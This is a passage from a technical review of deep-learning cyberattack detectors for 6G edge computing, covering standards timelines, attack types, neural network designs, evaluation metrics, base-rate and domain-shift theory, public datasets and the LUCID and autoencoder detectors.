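# Deep-learning cyberattack detection for edge computing in 6G networks: methods, data limits and adversarial weaknesses

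## 6G, edge computing and how a learned attack detector works

6G is the sixth generation of mobile networks, the planned successor to 5G. Edge computing means running software on servers at or near base stations, so that data need not travel to a distant data centre. The telecoms industry calls this multi-access edge computing, or MEC. Many engineers expect 6G to carry traffic for vehicles, power grids and factory robots, and some propose placing neural networks on the edge servers to recognise cyberattacks within milliseconds. An intrusion detection system is software that watches traffic or devices and raises an alarm on signs of an attack. A learned detector is an intrusion detection system that learns its decision rule from data, whereas older systems use rules written by people.

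Nobody has tested such a detector on a commercial 6G network, because no such network exists. The published experiments use 5G test networks, older traffic datasets, or simulations.

### The 6G specification in late 2026

Two organisations define 6G. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets minimum requirements and decides which radio technologies meet them. Its official name for 6G is IMT-2030. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the industry's standards partnership, writes the specifications and will submit them to the ITU for approval. Lee's *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization* compares the ITU to an architect and 3GPP to a builder.

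An ITU expert group agreed on 20 draft performance requirements in February 2026 and sent them for approval at a meeting scheduled for 1 December, according to ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026). The next step is the submission of candidate technologies in February 2027, according to ITU's *Workshop on IMT-2030 terrestrial radio interfaces*. 3GPP's June 2026 plenary in Singapore set the dates for Release 21, its first set of specifications to include 6G. *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety* (Lipford, 2026) lists them in full. The table combines the main dates from both bodies; a "freeze" is the point after which 3GPP normally accepts only corrections.

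| Date | Body | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2027 | ITU | Opens submission of candidate 6G radio technologies |
| March 2027 | 3GPP | Freezes the service requirements |
| June 2028 | 3GPP | Freezes the architecture |
| December 2028 | 3GPP | Freezes the protocols |
| March 2029 | 3GPP | Freezes the exact message and interface formats |
| June 2030 | ITU | Completes the final global specifications |

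Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* gives 2030 as the expected year of the first commercial systems.

Much of what a detector would depend on is still undecided. In June 2026 the study of the 6G system architecture was about half complete, according to Lipford, and 3GPP had set several security milestones for December. Tomás (2026) reported in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* that in October 3GPP was still weighing whether to build AI into the existing network functions, give it a separate domain, or adopt an architecture based on software agents. Anyone who builds a 6G detector today therefore has to guess where it will run and what data it will receive.

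For ordinary user traffic, the common expectation that 6G will resemble 5G seems reasonable. Ericsson reports that 6G will largely reuse 5G's channel codes and keep a very similar frame structure. The expectation is less well supported for signalling, the control messages devices use to attach to the network and request connections, because 3GPP has agreed on the general form of the link between base station and core network but has not yet chosen its protocols.

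Industry roadmaps for 6G set targets of around one terabit per second for peak rates and less than a millisecond for delays. ITU notes that even its own minimum requirements do not guarantee performance in real deployments. 6G security research is also at an early stage. AlphaGalileo's *New €8M EU Smart Networks 6G project* announced the launch of SHIELD-6G, an €8 million European project with 19 partners that still has to establish basic security guidelines for 6G and also plans to work on intrusion detection at the edge.

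### From a sensor to the core network

Imagine a temperature sensor in a factory. Its readings travel this way:

sensor → base station → edge server → core network → internet

The sensor transmits by radio to a base station, which has antennas and processing equipment. An operator can install the processing equipment as a single unit or split it into a distributed unit and a centralised unit. An edge server at or near the same site might run the factory's control program and respond to the sensor directly. The core network, further from the sensor, consists of the operator's central systems, which check the identity of devices, set up their connections and pass their traffic on to the internet.

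A typical edge server has 8 to 32 processor cores, 32 to 128 gigabytes of memory and perhaps a graphics processor, according to *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hussain, Bilal and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 studies. A detector has to share these modest resources with the operator's own software and outside companies' programs.

The factory may also have its own network slice, a virtual network with its own performance guarantees that shares physical equipment with other slices. One slice might guarantee very short delays for vehicles while another serves millions of slow electricity meters. Operators rent slices to customers whose security they cannot inspect. Because slices share radio equipment, an attacker can degrade one by overloading another.

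The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and the equipment that controls them. Operators traditionally bought most of it from one supplier. Open RAN (O-RAN) uses open interfaces, specified by the O-RAN Alliance, so that parts from different suppliers work together. Its design also includes controllers on which third parties can run programs, called xApps if they act in near real time and rApps if they act more slowly. An xApp could be an attack detector, but it could also be malicious software, which is one reason Hussain and colleagues consider O-RAN's openness a security risk as well as an opportunity.

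### Why detect attacks at the edge

The first argument for running the detector at the edge is delay. A collision warning between vehicles must arrive within a few milliseconds. Hussain and colleagues put the round trip to a cloud detector at 80 to 120 milliseconds, compared with under 10 at the edge. An attacker could cause a crash by delaying the warning long enough, without reading or altering it.

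*Internet of Everything in the 6G Era* (Choukri, Sabir and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate of 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025 and a projection of about 39 billion by 2030. Many of these devices never connect to a mobile network, so the figures overstate the load on 6G. Still, Hussain and colleagues expect a single 6G base station to produce more signalling and performance data than a human-supervised security centre could sort through in real time.

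The most specific argument for detecting attacks at the edge is that an edge server can receive four kinds of data that are hard to obtain together anywhere else. These are packets, radio measurements from an O-RAN controller, analytics from the core network, and call detail records, which operators keep for each call, text message, data session and handover between cells. Hussain and colleagues consider the edge the only place with fast access to all four. Their argument is based on 5G interfaces, so it will apply to 6G only if the new versions offer the same access. The data also arrive at very different speeds. Operators usually supply call records to analysts either one by one or as totals per cell over 5 to 15 minutes. The totals can help to reveal a slow campaign but are too slow for a response within milliseconds, which has to rely on packets and radio measurements.

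Running the detector at the edge has drawbacks. Each server covers only the cells attached to it, so an attack spread thinly over hundreds of cells may look harmless at each server unless the servers combine their results. Outside companies also run programs on these servers, so an intruder who takes over a server's platform software could obtain the detector's parameters and training data.

### The attacks in question

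A flood overwhelms a target with traffic. When many machines take part, it is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Some floods use ordinary internet traffic, such as requests for connections or web pages. Others are specific to mobile networks. An attacker can flood the tunnels that carry user data between the base station and the core, or send masses of text messages into a network slice that also delivers login codes and emergency alerts. Slow-rate attacks also deny service, but they use very little traffic. They hold many connections open until the server has none left for other users.

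In a scan, an attacker sends probes to many addresses or ports to find out which services respond. Scans do little damage themselves, but they often precede a more serious attack.

In a signalling storm, a group of hijacked devices repeatedly attaches to and detaches from the network, or keeps opening and closing radio connections. Each request costs the device almost nothing but sets off a chain of cryptographic checks and database lookups in the core. Hussain and colleagues express the effect in a simple formula. If a control function has capacity μ, and an attacker sends λ messages per second that each use up c units of it, the capacity left over is

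μ_eff = μ − λc

The slice fails once the remaining capacity, μ − cλ, falls below the capacity it requires, μ_req, which happens when λ > (μ − μ_req)/c. Suppose, for illustration, that the function can do 10,000 units of work per second, the slice needs 7,000, and each false request uses 3. Any rate above 1,000 false requests per second then makes the slice fail. A thousand short messages per second is very little data, so a detector that watches only traffic volume could easily miss the storm.

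An attacker may flood an edge server with traffic, plant a malicious program among those of its legitimate tenants, or use a compromised server to reach the core network. Attackers can also target the learned detector. An evasion attack changes malicious input so that the detector labels it harmless. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data or the model updates so that the detector learns the wrong rule.

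### One flow through a detector

Suppose a hijacked camera floods an edge server with connection requests. It sends 900 packets of 60 bytes each in 1.5 seconds, and receives 12 in reply. (The numbers are again invented.)

Monitoring software first groups packets that share the same pair of addresses, pair of ports and protocol. It then summarizes each group in one line, called a flow record. Here the record would show a duration of 1.5 seconds, 900 packets sent, 12 received, 54,000 bytes sent, and 900 packets carrying the flag used to open a connection.

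A second program turns the record into a feature vector, x = (x₁, …, x_d), whose d numbers, called features, are the detector's input. The program copies some features from the record and calculates others, such as the rate of 600 packets per second. It also puts them on a common scale, often by subtracting each feature's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the byte count, in the tens of thousands, would outweigh a feature that ranges from zero to one.

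The detector is a function f, with parameters θ set during training, that converts x into a score. If the score is 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the operator has chosen a threshold of 0.5, the system raises an alarm. The right response depends on the slice. Limiting the camera's traffic would probably be harmless, but doing the same on a vehicle slice could delay a safety message. Hussain and colleagues warn that, for such slices, blocking legitimate traffic can do more harm than missing an attack.

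Monitoring software normally completes a flow record only when the connection closes or a timer runs out. A detector that waits for complete records cannot react before then, however quickly its neural network computes the score.

Features can also come from sources other than flow records. An operator can use call records to calculate between 50 and 200 numbers per cell for each time window, including counts of call attempts, text messages and handovers. Radio and core equipment can supply the rate of attach messages and the share of connection attempts that fail. A signalling storm shows up in these two numbers but may leave no trace in flow records of user traffic, because the devices need not send any user traffic.

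### Three versions of the task

Hussain and colleagues find that the published work poses the detection problem in three ways:

- **Binary detection** gives one of two answers, attack or harmless: f(x) ∈ {0, 1}.
- **Multi-class classification** also names the type of traffic, for instance harmless, flood or scan: f(x) ∈ {1, …, K}.
- **Anomaly scoring** gives a number s(x) ≥ 0 that measures how far the input departs from normal traffic.

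Binary detection and multi-class classification both need labelled examples of attacks. During training, an algorithm runs these examples through the network, measures the error with a loss function, and adjusts the network's parameters θ in small steps to reduce it. Since attacks usually make up less than one per cent of the samples, designers often give errors on attacks extra weight. Knowing the type of attack helps the operator choose a suitable response, but a classifier can only identify types that were in its training data.

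Anomaly scoring can learn from harmless traffic alone, so it is useful where labelled attacks are scarce, and in principle it can flag previously unseen attacks. But unusual traffic is often harmless. When a football match ends, for example, thousands of phones near the stadium become active at once, and the cell's traffic measurements may resemble those of an attack.

### The basic neural networks

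A **feed-forward network** passes the feature vector x through layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function. With one hidden layer, h = max(0, W₁x + b₁), and the score is σ(w₂·h + b₂), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The nonlinear step lets the network represent combinations, such as "many packets and few replies", that a weighted sum cannot. The network scores each flow without using earlier flows.

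**Convolutional networks** slide a small set of weights, called a filter, across the input and apply the same calculation at every position. This suits data in which neighbouring values are related. For example, given a map of a city's mobile cells, a convolutional network can compare each cell with the cells around it. Researchers also apply these networks to short sequences of packets. They are less useful for a single flow record because the order of its columns is arbitrary.

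A **recurrent network** reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. At step t it computes h_t = φ(Wx_t + Uh_{t−1} + b), where x_t is the new input, h_{t−1} is the summary so far, and φ is a nonlinear function. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common variant, adds gates that control how much of the old summary to keep. The length of the input history matters because attacks unfold at different speeds. Hussain and colleagues describe signalling storms that build up over seconds and slow attacks across slices that take hours. A network that receives only ten seconds of history is unlikely to detect the slow attacks.

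An **autoencoder** is trained to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The squeeze prevents simple copying, so the network has to exploit regularities in the training data. If those data contain only harmless traffic, the output g(x) will usually be close to x for harmless inputs and further away for strange ones. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the two:

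s(x) = ‖x − g(x)‖²

The autoencoder might reconstruct a harmless flow with scaled features (0.20, 0.50, 0.10) as (0.25, 0.45, 0.10). The error is 0.05² + 0.05² + 0² = 0.005. For a flood with features (0.90, 1.00, 0.00) and reconstruction (0.40, 0.60, 0.10), the error is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. The operator might set the threshold at the value that 99 per cent of known harmless flows stay below, accepting that about one in a hundred will trigger a false alarm. An attack that closely imitates normal traffic will have a small error and pass unnoticed.

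Researchers also combine these designs, and some use newer ones such as transformers or neural networks that operate on graphs of connected devices. Older statistical methods remain competitive. Decision-tree ensembles can process a record in microseconds, and Hussain and colleagues report that operators tend to use simple methods as a first filter and send only the traffic those methods flag to a deep network.

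### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 flows, of which 200 are attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags: 180/200, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks: 180/220, or about 82 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that the detector flags as an attack: 40/800, or 5 per cent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

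F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to about 0.86 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.

Many papers report accuracy first, meaning the share of all flows that the detector labels correctly. Accuracy in this example is 94 per cent, but a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 80 per cent, and more on traffic with fewer attacks. Precision, by contrast, falls as attacks become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

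All these figures are measured at a single threshold. Raising the threshold usually removes some false alarms but misses more attacks, so two detectors are hard to compare unless their results are reported at the same false-positive rate or across a range of thresholds.

With several attack types, evaluators must also choose how to average the scores. Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.99 on a common type with 950 flows and 0.40 on a rare type with 50. Weighting by the number of flows gives an average of 0.96, while counting both types equally gives 0.70. Only the second average is low enough to suggest that the detector does badly on the rare attack.

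## Theory: rare attacks, false alarms and changed networks

In the example above, 82 per cent of the detector's alarms were real, but a fifth of the flows in the test set were attacks. Attacks on a live network are usually far rarer. If one flow in 10,000 were an attack, and the detector's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, fewer than one in 500 of its alarms would be real. The same arithmetic applies to every detector. Two other arguments, about attacks and networks that differ from the training data, apply almost as widely.

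### The base rate

The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks. People tend to ignore it when they judge how far to trust an alarm. Axelsson (2000) worked out the consequences of this mistake for network security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Among N flows, πN are attacks, and the detector flags rπN of them. The remaining (1 − π)N flows are harmless, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

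precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Bayes' rule converts the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm.

Suppose one flow in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has a recall of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A million flows then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless flows. The detector raises 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 99/10,098, or about 1 per cent.

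Half the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires a false-positive rate of f = rπ/(1 − π) = 0.99 × 0.0001/0.9999, or about 0.01 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the false-positive rate has to be about as small as the base rate. In the table, recall stays at 99 per cent and the false-positive rate varies.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million flows | Precision |
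| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

Recall has much less influence. Raising it from 99 to 100 per cent in the first row would add one real alarm to the 10,098.

Axelsson's own example was a small office network that logged a million records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision was 66 per cent at perfect recall and 58 per cent at a recall of 70 per cent. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

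An edge detector that responds within milliseconds leaves no time for a person to check the alarm. In the worked example, automatic blocking would cut off one harmless flow in every hundred.

Common ways of reporting results can hide this problem. The detector with 1 per cent precision has an accuracy of 99 per cent, because it correctly ignores 989,901 harmless flows. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure because it gives a correctly ignored packet the same weight as a detected attack. The ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, can also hide low precision. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, constructed an example with 100 harmless samples for every attack. The ROC curve looked excellent, but a plot of precision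 against recall showed that the detector was too unreliable for many security uses.

### From rates to alarms per hour

In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) applied the precision formula to a detector for industrial gateways, the small computers between a factory's network and the company's office network. Their detector combines a recurrent network with a short decision tree. They chose its threshold to keep false positives at or below 1 per cent on separate data, then measured its error rates on CIC-DDoS2019, a public dataset of DDoS traffic.

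By the study's calculation, 62 per cent of alarms would be genuine if 1 per cent of real traffic were malicious, but only 14 per cent would be if the share were 0.1 per cent. A gateway handling 340 flows per second would raise about 7,400 false alarms an hour. A stricter limit of 0.1 per cent would cut these to 313 an hour, and on this dataset it raised the share of missed attacks only from 0.08 to 0.11 per cent. The calculation assumes that both error rates would be the same on a working factory network, which the study did not test.

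Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. On another public dataset, CICIoT23, Alemayehu and colleagues had 469,029 test samples, but only 12,019 were harmless. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent would be expected to raise about one false alarm on these harmless samples, which is too few to distinguish that rate from one three times as high. The samples also overlapped, making the estimate less certain. The measured false-positive rate was about 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.42 to 1.74 per cent. When attacks are rare, precision is roughly inversely proportional to the false-positive rate, so expected precision varies by a factor of about four across this interval alone.

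The result also depends on what counts as one event. Erbacher imagines an organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37 per cent of those packets cause false alarms, the organisation gets about 443,000 an hour. If each analyst handles 12 alarms an hour, each shift would need almost 37,000 analysts. The number is this high because he treats every packet as a separate event. An operator would normally group related packets, and Erbacher suggests merging repeated alerts and removing traffic already known to be legitimate.

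The base rate still matters after grouping. A flood may supply most of the flows on a link while it lasts, but an edge detector also has to watch during the quiet weeks. If a detector gives one verdict per cell every ten seconds, it gives 259,200 per cell in 30 days. If the only attack in that time is a ten-minute flood, 60 of those verdicts concern the attack. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, about 2,590 of the others would be false alarms.

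Requiring a second detector to confirm each alarm can greatly reduce false alarms. If two detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and their mistakes are independent, both will flag the same harmless event only 0.01 per cent of the time. In practice, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A crowd leaving a stadium could trigger false alarms in both detectors, particularly if they receive the same measurements.

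### Attacks unlike the training data

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a different objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is good at finding things that resemble its training examples, while a security team most needs to find attacks that nobody has seen before. An online shop can recommend products similar to past purchases, and a poor recommendation does little harm. A network defender faces an opponent who looks for new ways to attack, and both missed attacks and false alarms have serious consequences.

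The "closed world" of the title is the assumption that the known categories cover everything that can occur. A multi-class classifier normally makes this assumption because it gives each category a score and the scores add up to 1. A classifier with the categories "harmless", "flood" and "scan" has to put a signalling storm into one of the three. It might give "harmless" a score of 0.97, but that score reflects only how the traffic compares with the three categories in the training data, not the probability that the traffic is safe.

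How much this matters depends on the attack. Many floods reuse old tools and resemble earlier ones, so a classifier may recognise them well. Hand-written rules also struggle with new attacks. Axelsson discusses a test that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which every detector relied on signatures, or descriptions of known attacks. Their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them.

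The usual way to handle a shortage of attack examples is to use an anomaly detector, which learns only from normal traffic. This partly solves the problem but causes more false alarms. If the threshold is set at the 99th percentile of anomaly scores for harmless flows, and one flow in 10,000 is an attack, only about 1 per cent of alarms are real attacks, even if the detector catches every attack. Moving the threshold to the 99.99th percentile would cut false alarms a hundredfold but let more attacks through.

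Sometimes no threshold can separate attacks from harmless traffic well enough. Suppose 100 flows in a million are attacks, and one harmless flow in 1,000 looks at least as strange as they do. A threshold that catches every attack will also flag about 1,000 harmless flows, for a precision of about 9 per cent. The operator needs a new feature that distinguishes the two groups, because more training on the old features will not do so.

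Normal traffic also changes, for example after a software update, and a detector trained on last month's traffic may flag the new pattern. Axelsson points out that if the detector keeps learning, an attacker can gradually train it to accept malicious behaviour as normal. The anomaly detectors he plotted in 2000 had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than his example required. Two decades later, Erbacher put the rate at around 1 per cent for most detectors of this general kind and 0.1 per cent for the rare exception. Training a detector only on normal traffic does not protect it against a change of network either. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites experiments by Verkerken and colleagues in which the performance of such models dropped substantially after such a change.

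### A bound on the error in a new network

An operator may want to train a detector on one network and run it on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly this can go. Let S be the old network, T the new one, and H the set of all detectors that a given type of model can represent. For any detector h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

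Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of flows that h mislabels on the old and new networks. If h mislabels one flow in a hundred on the old network, ε_S(h) is 0.01.

The term d(S, T) measures how far the two networks differ in the ways that matter to this type of model. Any two detectors in H disagree on some fraction of flows in each network, and d is twice the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of detectors. For example, two detectors might be identical except that one also flags every flow longer than ten minutes. In an office network where 1 per cent of flows last that long, the detectors disagree only on those flows, so the old data contain little evidence about which is better. In a network of video cameras they might disagree on 30 per cent of flows, in which case this pair alone makes ½d at least 0.29.

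The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest ε_S + ε_T that any single detector in H could achieve, even if trained on labelled traffic from both networks. Suppose the electricity meters on one network disconnect and reattach every few minutes to save power, while on the other only hijacked devices do so. If the features don't otherwise distinguish the two cases, every detector will misclassify this behaviour on one of the networks, and λ will be large.

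The proof is short. Let h* be the detector with the best joint error, and let ε(h, h*) be the share of flows on which h and h* disagree. Whenever h is wrong on the new network, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)

The disagreement between h and h* on the new network exceeds that on the old one by at most ½d, by the definition of d. On the old network, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of flows. Adding these gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

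An operator can roughly estimate d without labelled attacks by training a classifier to distinguish the old network's traffic from the new network's. The estimate ranges from 0, if the classifier does no better than chance, to 2, if it is always right. This method tends to underestimate d. Estimating λ is harder because it requires labelled traffic from the new network, and Ben-David and colleagues note that an operator with enough of it would not need to transfer a detector.

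Some training methods try to reduce d by training the detector to use internal features that do not reveal which network a flow came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this cannot help if no single classifier works well on both networks. In the meter example, making the two networks look alike would still leave the detector unable to tell a power-saving meter from a hijacked one. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with the distance between the two networks' labelling rules, which makes it explicit that the networks must have similar traffic and that the same behaviour must mean the same thing in both.

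In an invented example where the error on the old network is 0.01, ½d is 0.29 and λ is 0.02, the error on the new network can be at most 0.32. It could also be as low as 0.01, because any detector's errors on the two networks must add up to at least λ. A small total guarantees that the detector will transfer, but with a large total it may or may not.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) shows that d can reach its maximum after a change that nobody expects to cause trouble. In its example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel is always red, and then receives photos in which that pixel is yellow. The equivalent for traffic would be an old network that uses only version 4 of the internet protocol and a new one that uses only version 6. One possible detector ignores the version number, and another matches it under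 version 4 but gives the opposite verdicts under version 6. The two detectors agree on all the old data and disagree on every flow in the new data, so ½d is 1. The bound has to cover both, although ordinary training might never produce the second.

Aaronson and colleagues give a less demanding condition, under which the two networks need to match only on the features that the detector uses and those that determine the correct answer. Their guarantee applies to rules that depend on few features. This favors a detector with a few well-understood inputs, because an engineer can at least compare those inputs across networks. Checking the condition would be much harder for a large neural network with dozens of inputs.

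The bound can still be a useful guide. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon product reviews, training classifiers on one type of product to recognise positive and negative reviews of clothing. The more distant product types produced higher errors, although for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above one half, which made the bound useless for predicting the error rate itself. An operator choosing between several old networks as a source of training data might therefore start with the one whose data a classifier separates least accurately from the new network's.

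The bound is also less informative for intrusion detection because attacks are rare and its error is an average over all flows. If one flow in 10,000 is an attack on both networks, a detector that never raises an alarm has an error of 0.01 per cent on each, and λ is at most 0.02 per cent. A detector could therefore miss every attack and still meet a guarantee of less than 1 per cent error on the new network. To get a useful guarantee about recall, an evaluator would have to apply the bound to attack traffic separately, which requires examples of attacks from the new network.

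## Detection accuracy reported on a single dataset

Researchers usually test a detector by splitting one traffic dataset at random. They train on the larger part, often 70 to 90 per cent of the data, and measure accuracy on the rest. The test traffic therefore comes from the same network and the same attack tools as the training traffic.

Most of the evidence for edge detectors is accuracy reported on a single dataset. Hussain and colleagues compared 28 detectors in their 2026 review and graded the evidence for each. They graded 21 as tested on public benchmarks and only one as tested on real 5G or Open RAN equipment.

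### The public datasets

The ten datasets below recur throughout this work. Their sizes are rounded, and the units differ because some contain connections or flows and others log entries.

| Dataset | Year | Origin | Size | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KDD Cup 99 | 1999 | Simulated traffic from a 1998 DARPA test | 4.9 million | Denial of service, probes, remote break-ins, users seizing administrator rights |
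| NSL-KDD | 2009 | KDD Cup 99 without its duplicates | 148,000 | As above |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | University of New South Wales laboratory | 2.5 million | 9 families, including worms and backdoors |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 2017 | University of New Brunswick test network | 2.8 million | 8 families, including floods, port scans and password guessing |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 2018 | University of New Brunswick and partners | 4.5 million in the version discussed below | Floods, bots, infiltration, password guessing, SQL injection |
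| CICDDoS2019 | 2019 | University of New Brunswick | Tens of millions | 13 kinds of DDoS |
| Bot-IoT | 2019 | University of New South Wales, simulated devices | 73 million | Probes, floods, data theft |
| TON_IoT | 2022 | University of New South Wales, home and industrial devices | 22 million | 9 types, including ransomware |
| Edge-IIoTset | 2022 | Laboratory with industrial sensors | 21 million | 14 types |
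| CICIoT2023 | 2023 | University of New Brunswick, 105 devices | 47 million | 33 types |

To make datasets like these, researchers typically set up a small network, generate harmless traffic with software, attack the network with known tools at known times, and label the traffic accordingly. The New Brunswick team, for instance, derived statistical profiles of web, email and file-transfer use from real traffic, then used programs to generate traffic that matched them. Much of the method's appeal is that operators can rarely label live traffic so completely.

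None of the ten datasets contains 6G traffic. Hussain and colleagues examined seven of them and found no 5G radio signalling, no headers from the tunnels between base station and core, and no information about network slices. A signalling storm cannot appear in such data, so a detector trained on it cannot learn to recognise one.

The mix of traffic also differs greatly between datasets. Harmless samples made up under 3 per cent of the CICIoT2023 test data in the gateway study described earlier, but 63 per cent of the version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 used in *Towards Intelligent Threat Detection in 6G Networks Using Deep Autoencoder* (Mhawi, Oleiwi and Al-Raweshidy, 2025). Only 53 of that version's 4.5 million records are SQL injections, attacks that insert database commands into a web form. A test set with 30 per cent of the data would contain about 16 of them, and a detector that missed them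 all would lose about a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy.

### LUCID, a small network from 2020

Several later designs build on Doriguzzi-Corin, Millar and colleagues (2020), in *LUCID*, who wanted a DDoS detector small enough for an edge device. To avoid waiting for complete flow records, LUCID works on packets:

1. It collects traffic for t seconds, groups the packets by flow, and keeps up to n packets from each flow.
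2. It describes each packet by 11 numbers, including its length, its arrival time within the flow and several header flags. It leaves out addresses and ports, since these would identify particular machines in the test network.
3. It scales the numbers to the range from 0 to 1 and fills any unused rows with zeros. Each flow is now a matrix F with n rows and 11 columns.
4. It slides 64 filters down the matrix. Each filter covers three consecutive packets, and at position i filter k gives a_{k,i} = max(0, W_k · F_{i…i+2} + b_k).
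5. For each filter it keeps only the largest value, z_k = max_i a_{k,i}, so a suspicious pattern counts equally wherever it occurs in the flow.
6. It combines the 64 values into a score, p = σ(v · z + c), and raises an alarm if p exceeds 0.5.

The whole network has only 2,241 parameters. Each of the 64 filters has 3 × 11 weights and one constant, which makes 2,176 parameters, and the last step adds 65.

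Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues took DDoS traffic from three New Brunswick datasets, dated 2012, 2017 and 2018, and added an equal number of harmless flows from each. They used 90 per cent for training and validation and 10 per cent for testing. LUCID can cut a long flow into several samples, so they kept all samples from the same flow on one side of this split to prevent the test set from containing fragments of flows used in training. After trying 2,835 combinations of settings, they chose n = 100 packets and t = 100 seconds.

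For comparison, they rebuilt an earlier detector, a stacked LSTM with just over a million parameters, and trained it on the same data. The scores are percentages.

| Test data | LUCID, F1 | LSTM network, F1 | LUCID, false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 98.89 | 98.80 | 1.79 |
| 2017 | 99.66 | 99.68 | 0.59 |
| 2018 | 99.87 | 99.87 | 0.16 |
| Combined | 99.46 | 99.43 | 0.87 |

The larger network has about 450 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its detection accuracy was practically the same. Because both networks used the same training set and the same test set, this is good evidence that the smaller one is sufficient for these attacks.

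Half of the flows used to calculate these scores were attacks. If only one flow in 10,000 were an attack and LUCID's error rates on the combined data stayed the same, about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. Its false-positive rate also varies elevenfold between the 2012 and 2018 data, although all the data came from the same university.

Two further measurements suggest that the task was fairly easy. F1 on the validation data was 99.34 per cent when the filters covered one packet at a time and 99.50 per cent when they covered three, so the network needed very little information about the order of packets. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues also measured which inputs activated the filters most strongly during attacks. The second strongest was a group of header flags, which were set to forbid splitting the packet into fragments in 99.99 per cent of attack packets and about 92 per cent of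 harmless ones. The researchers took this as a sign that LUCID had learned something relevant. It could equally result from how the attack software sets the flags, in which case an attacker could change them without weakening the flood.

An early version, trained only on the 2012 data, missed about 17 per cent of the attacks in the 2017 data, so the team trained the final version on all three datasets. That raised the scores but left no unseen dataset to test it on.

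### An autoencoder for 6G base stations

Paolini, Valcarenghi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Clustering Based on Deep Embeddings for Threat Detection in 6G Networks*, kept LUCID's packet matrix but replaced its classifier, which needs labelled attacks, with a method that learns without labels. They propose running the method at the base station, alongside a local copy of the core network function that forwards user traffic. It could then read packets before they enter the tunnel to the core.

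The first part is an autoencoder. Its encoder passes the matrix through five convolutional layers and two ordinary ones, reducing it to a list of 16 numbers, h. After training, Paolini and colleagues discard the decoder, which rebuilds the input, and use h instead of the reconstruction error.

The second part groups the values of h into clusters. It uses a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of K bell-shaped clouds. Cloud k has a centre μ_k, a spread σ_k and a weight φ_k, and the weights add up to 1. The density of the blend at h is

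q(h) = Σ_k φ_k N(h | μ_k, σ_k)

where N is the height of the bell curve. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation fits the clouds to the data by repeating two steps. It first calculates the share of each cloud in explaining each flow i:

γ_{i,k} = φ_k N(h_i | μ_k, σ_k) / q(h_i)

It then moves each centre to the average of all flows, weighted by these shares, and updates the spreads and weights in the same way. It stops when the changes become very small.

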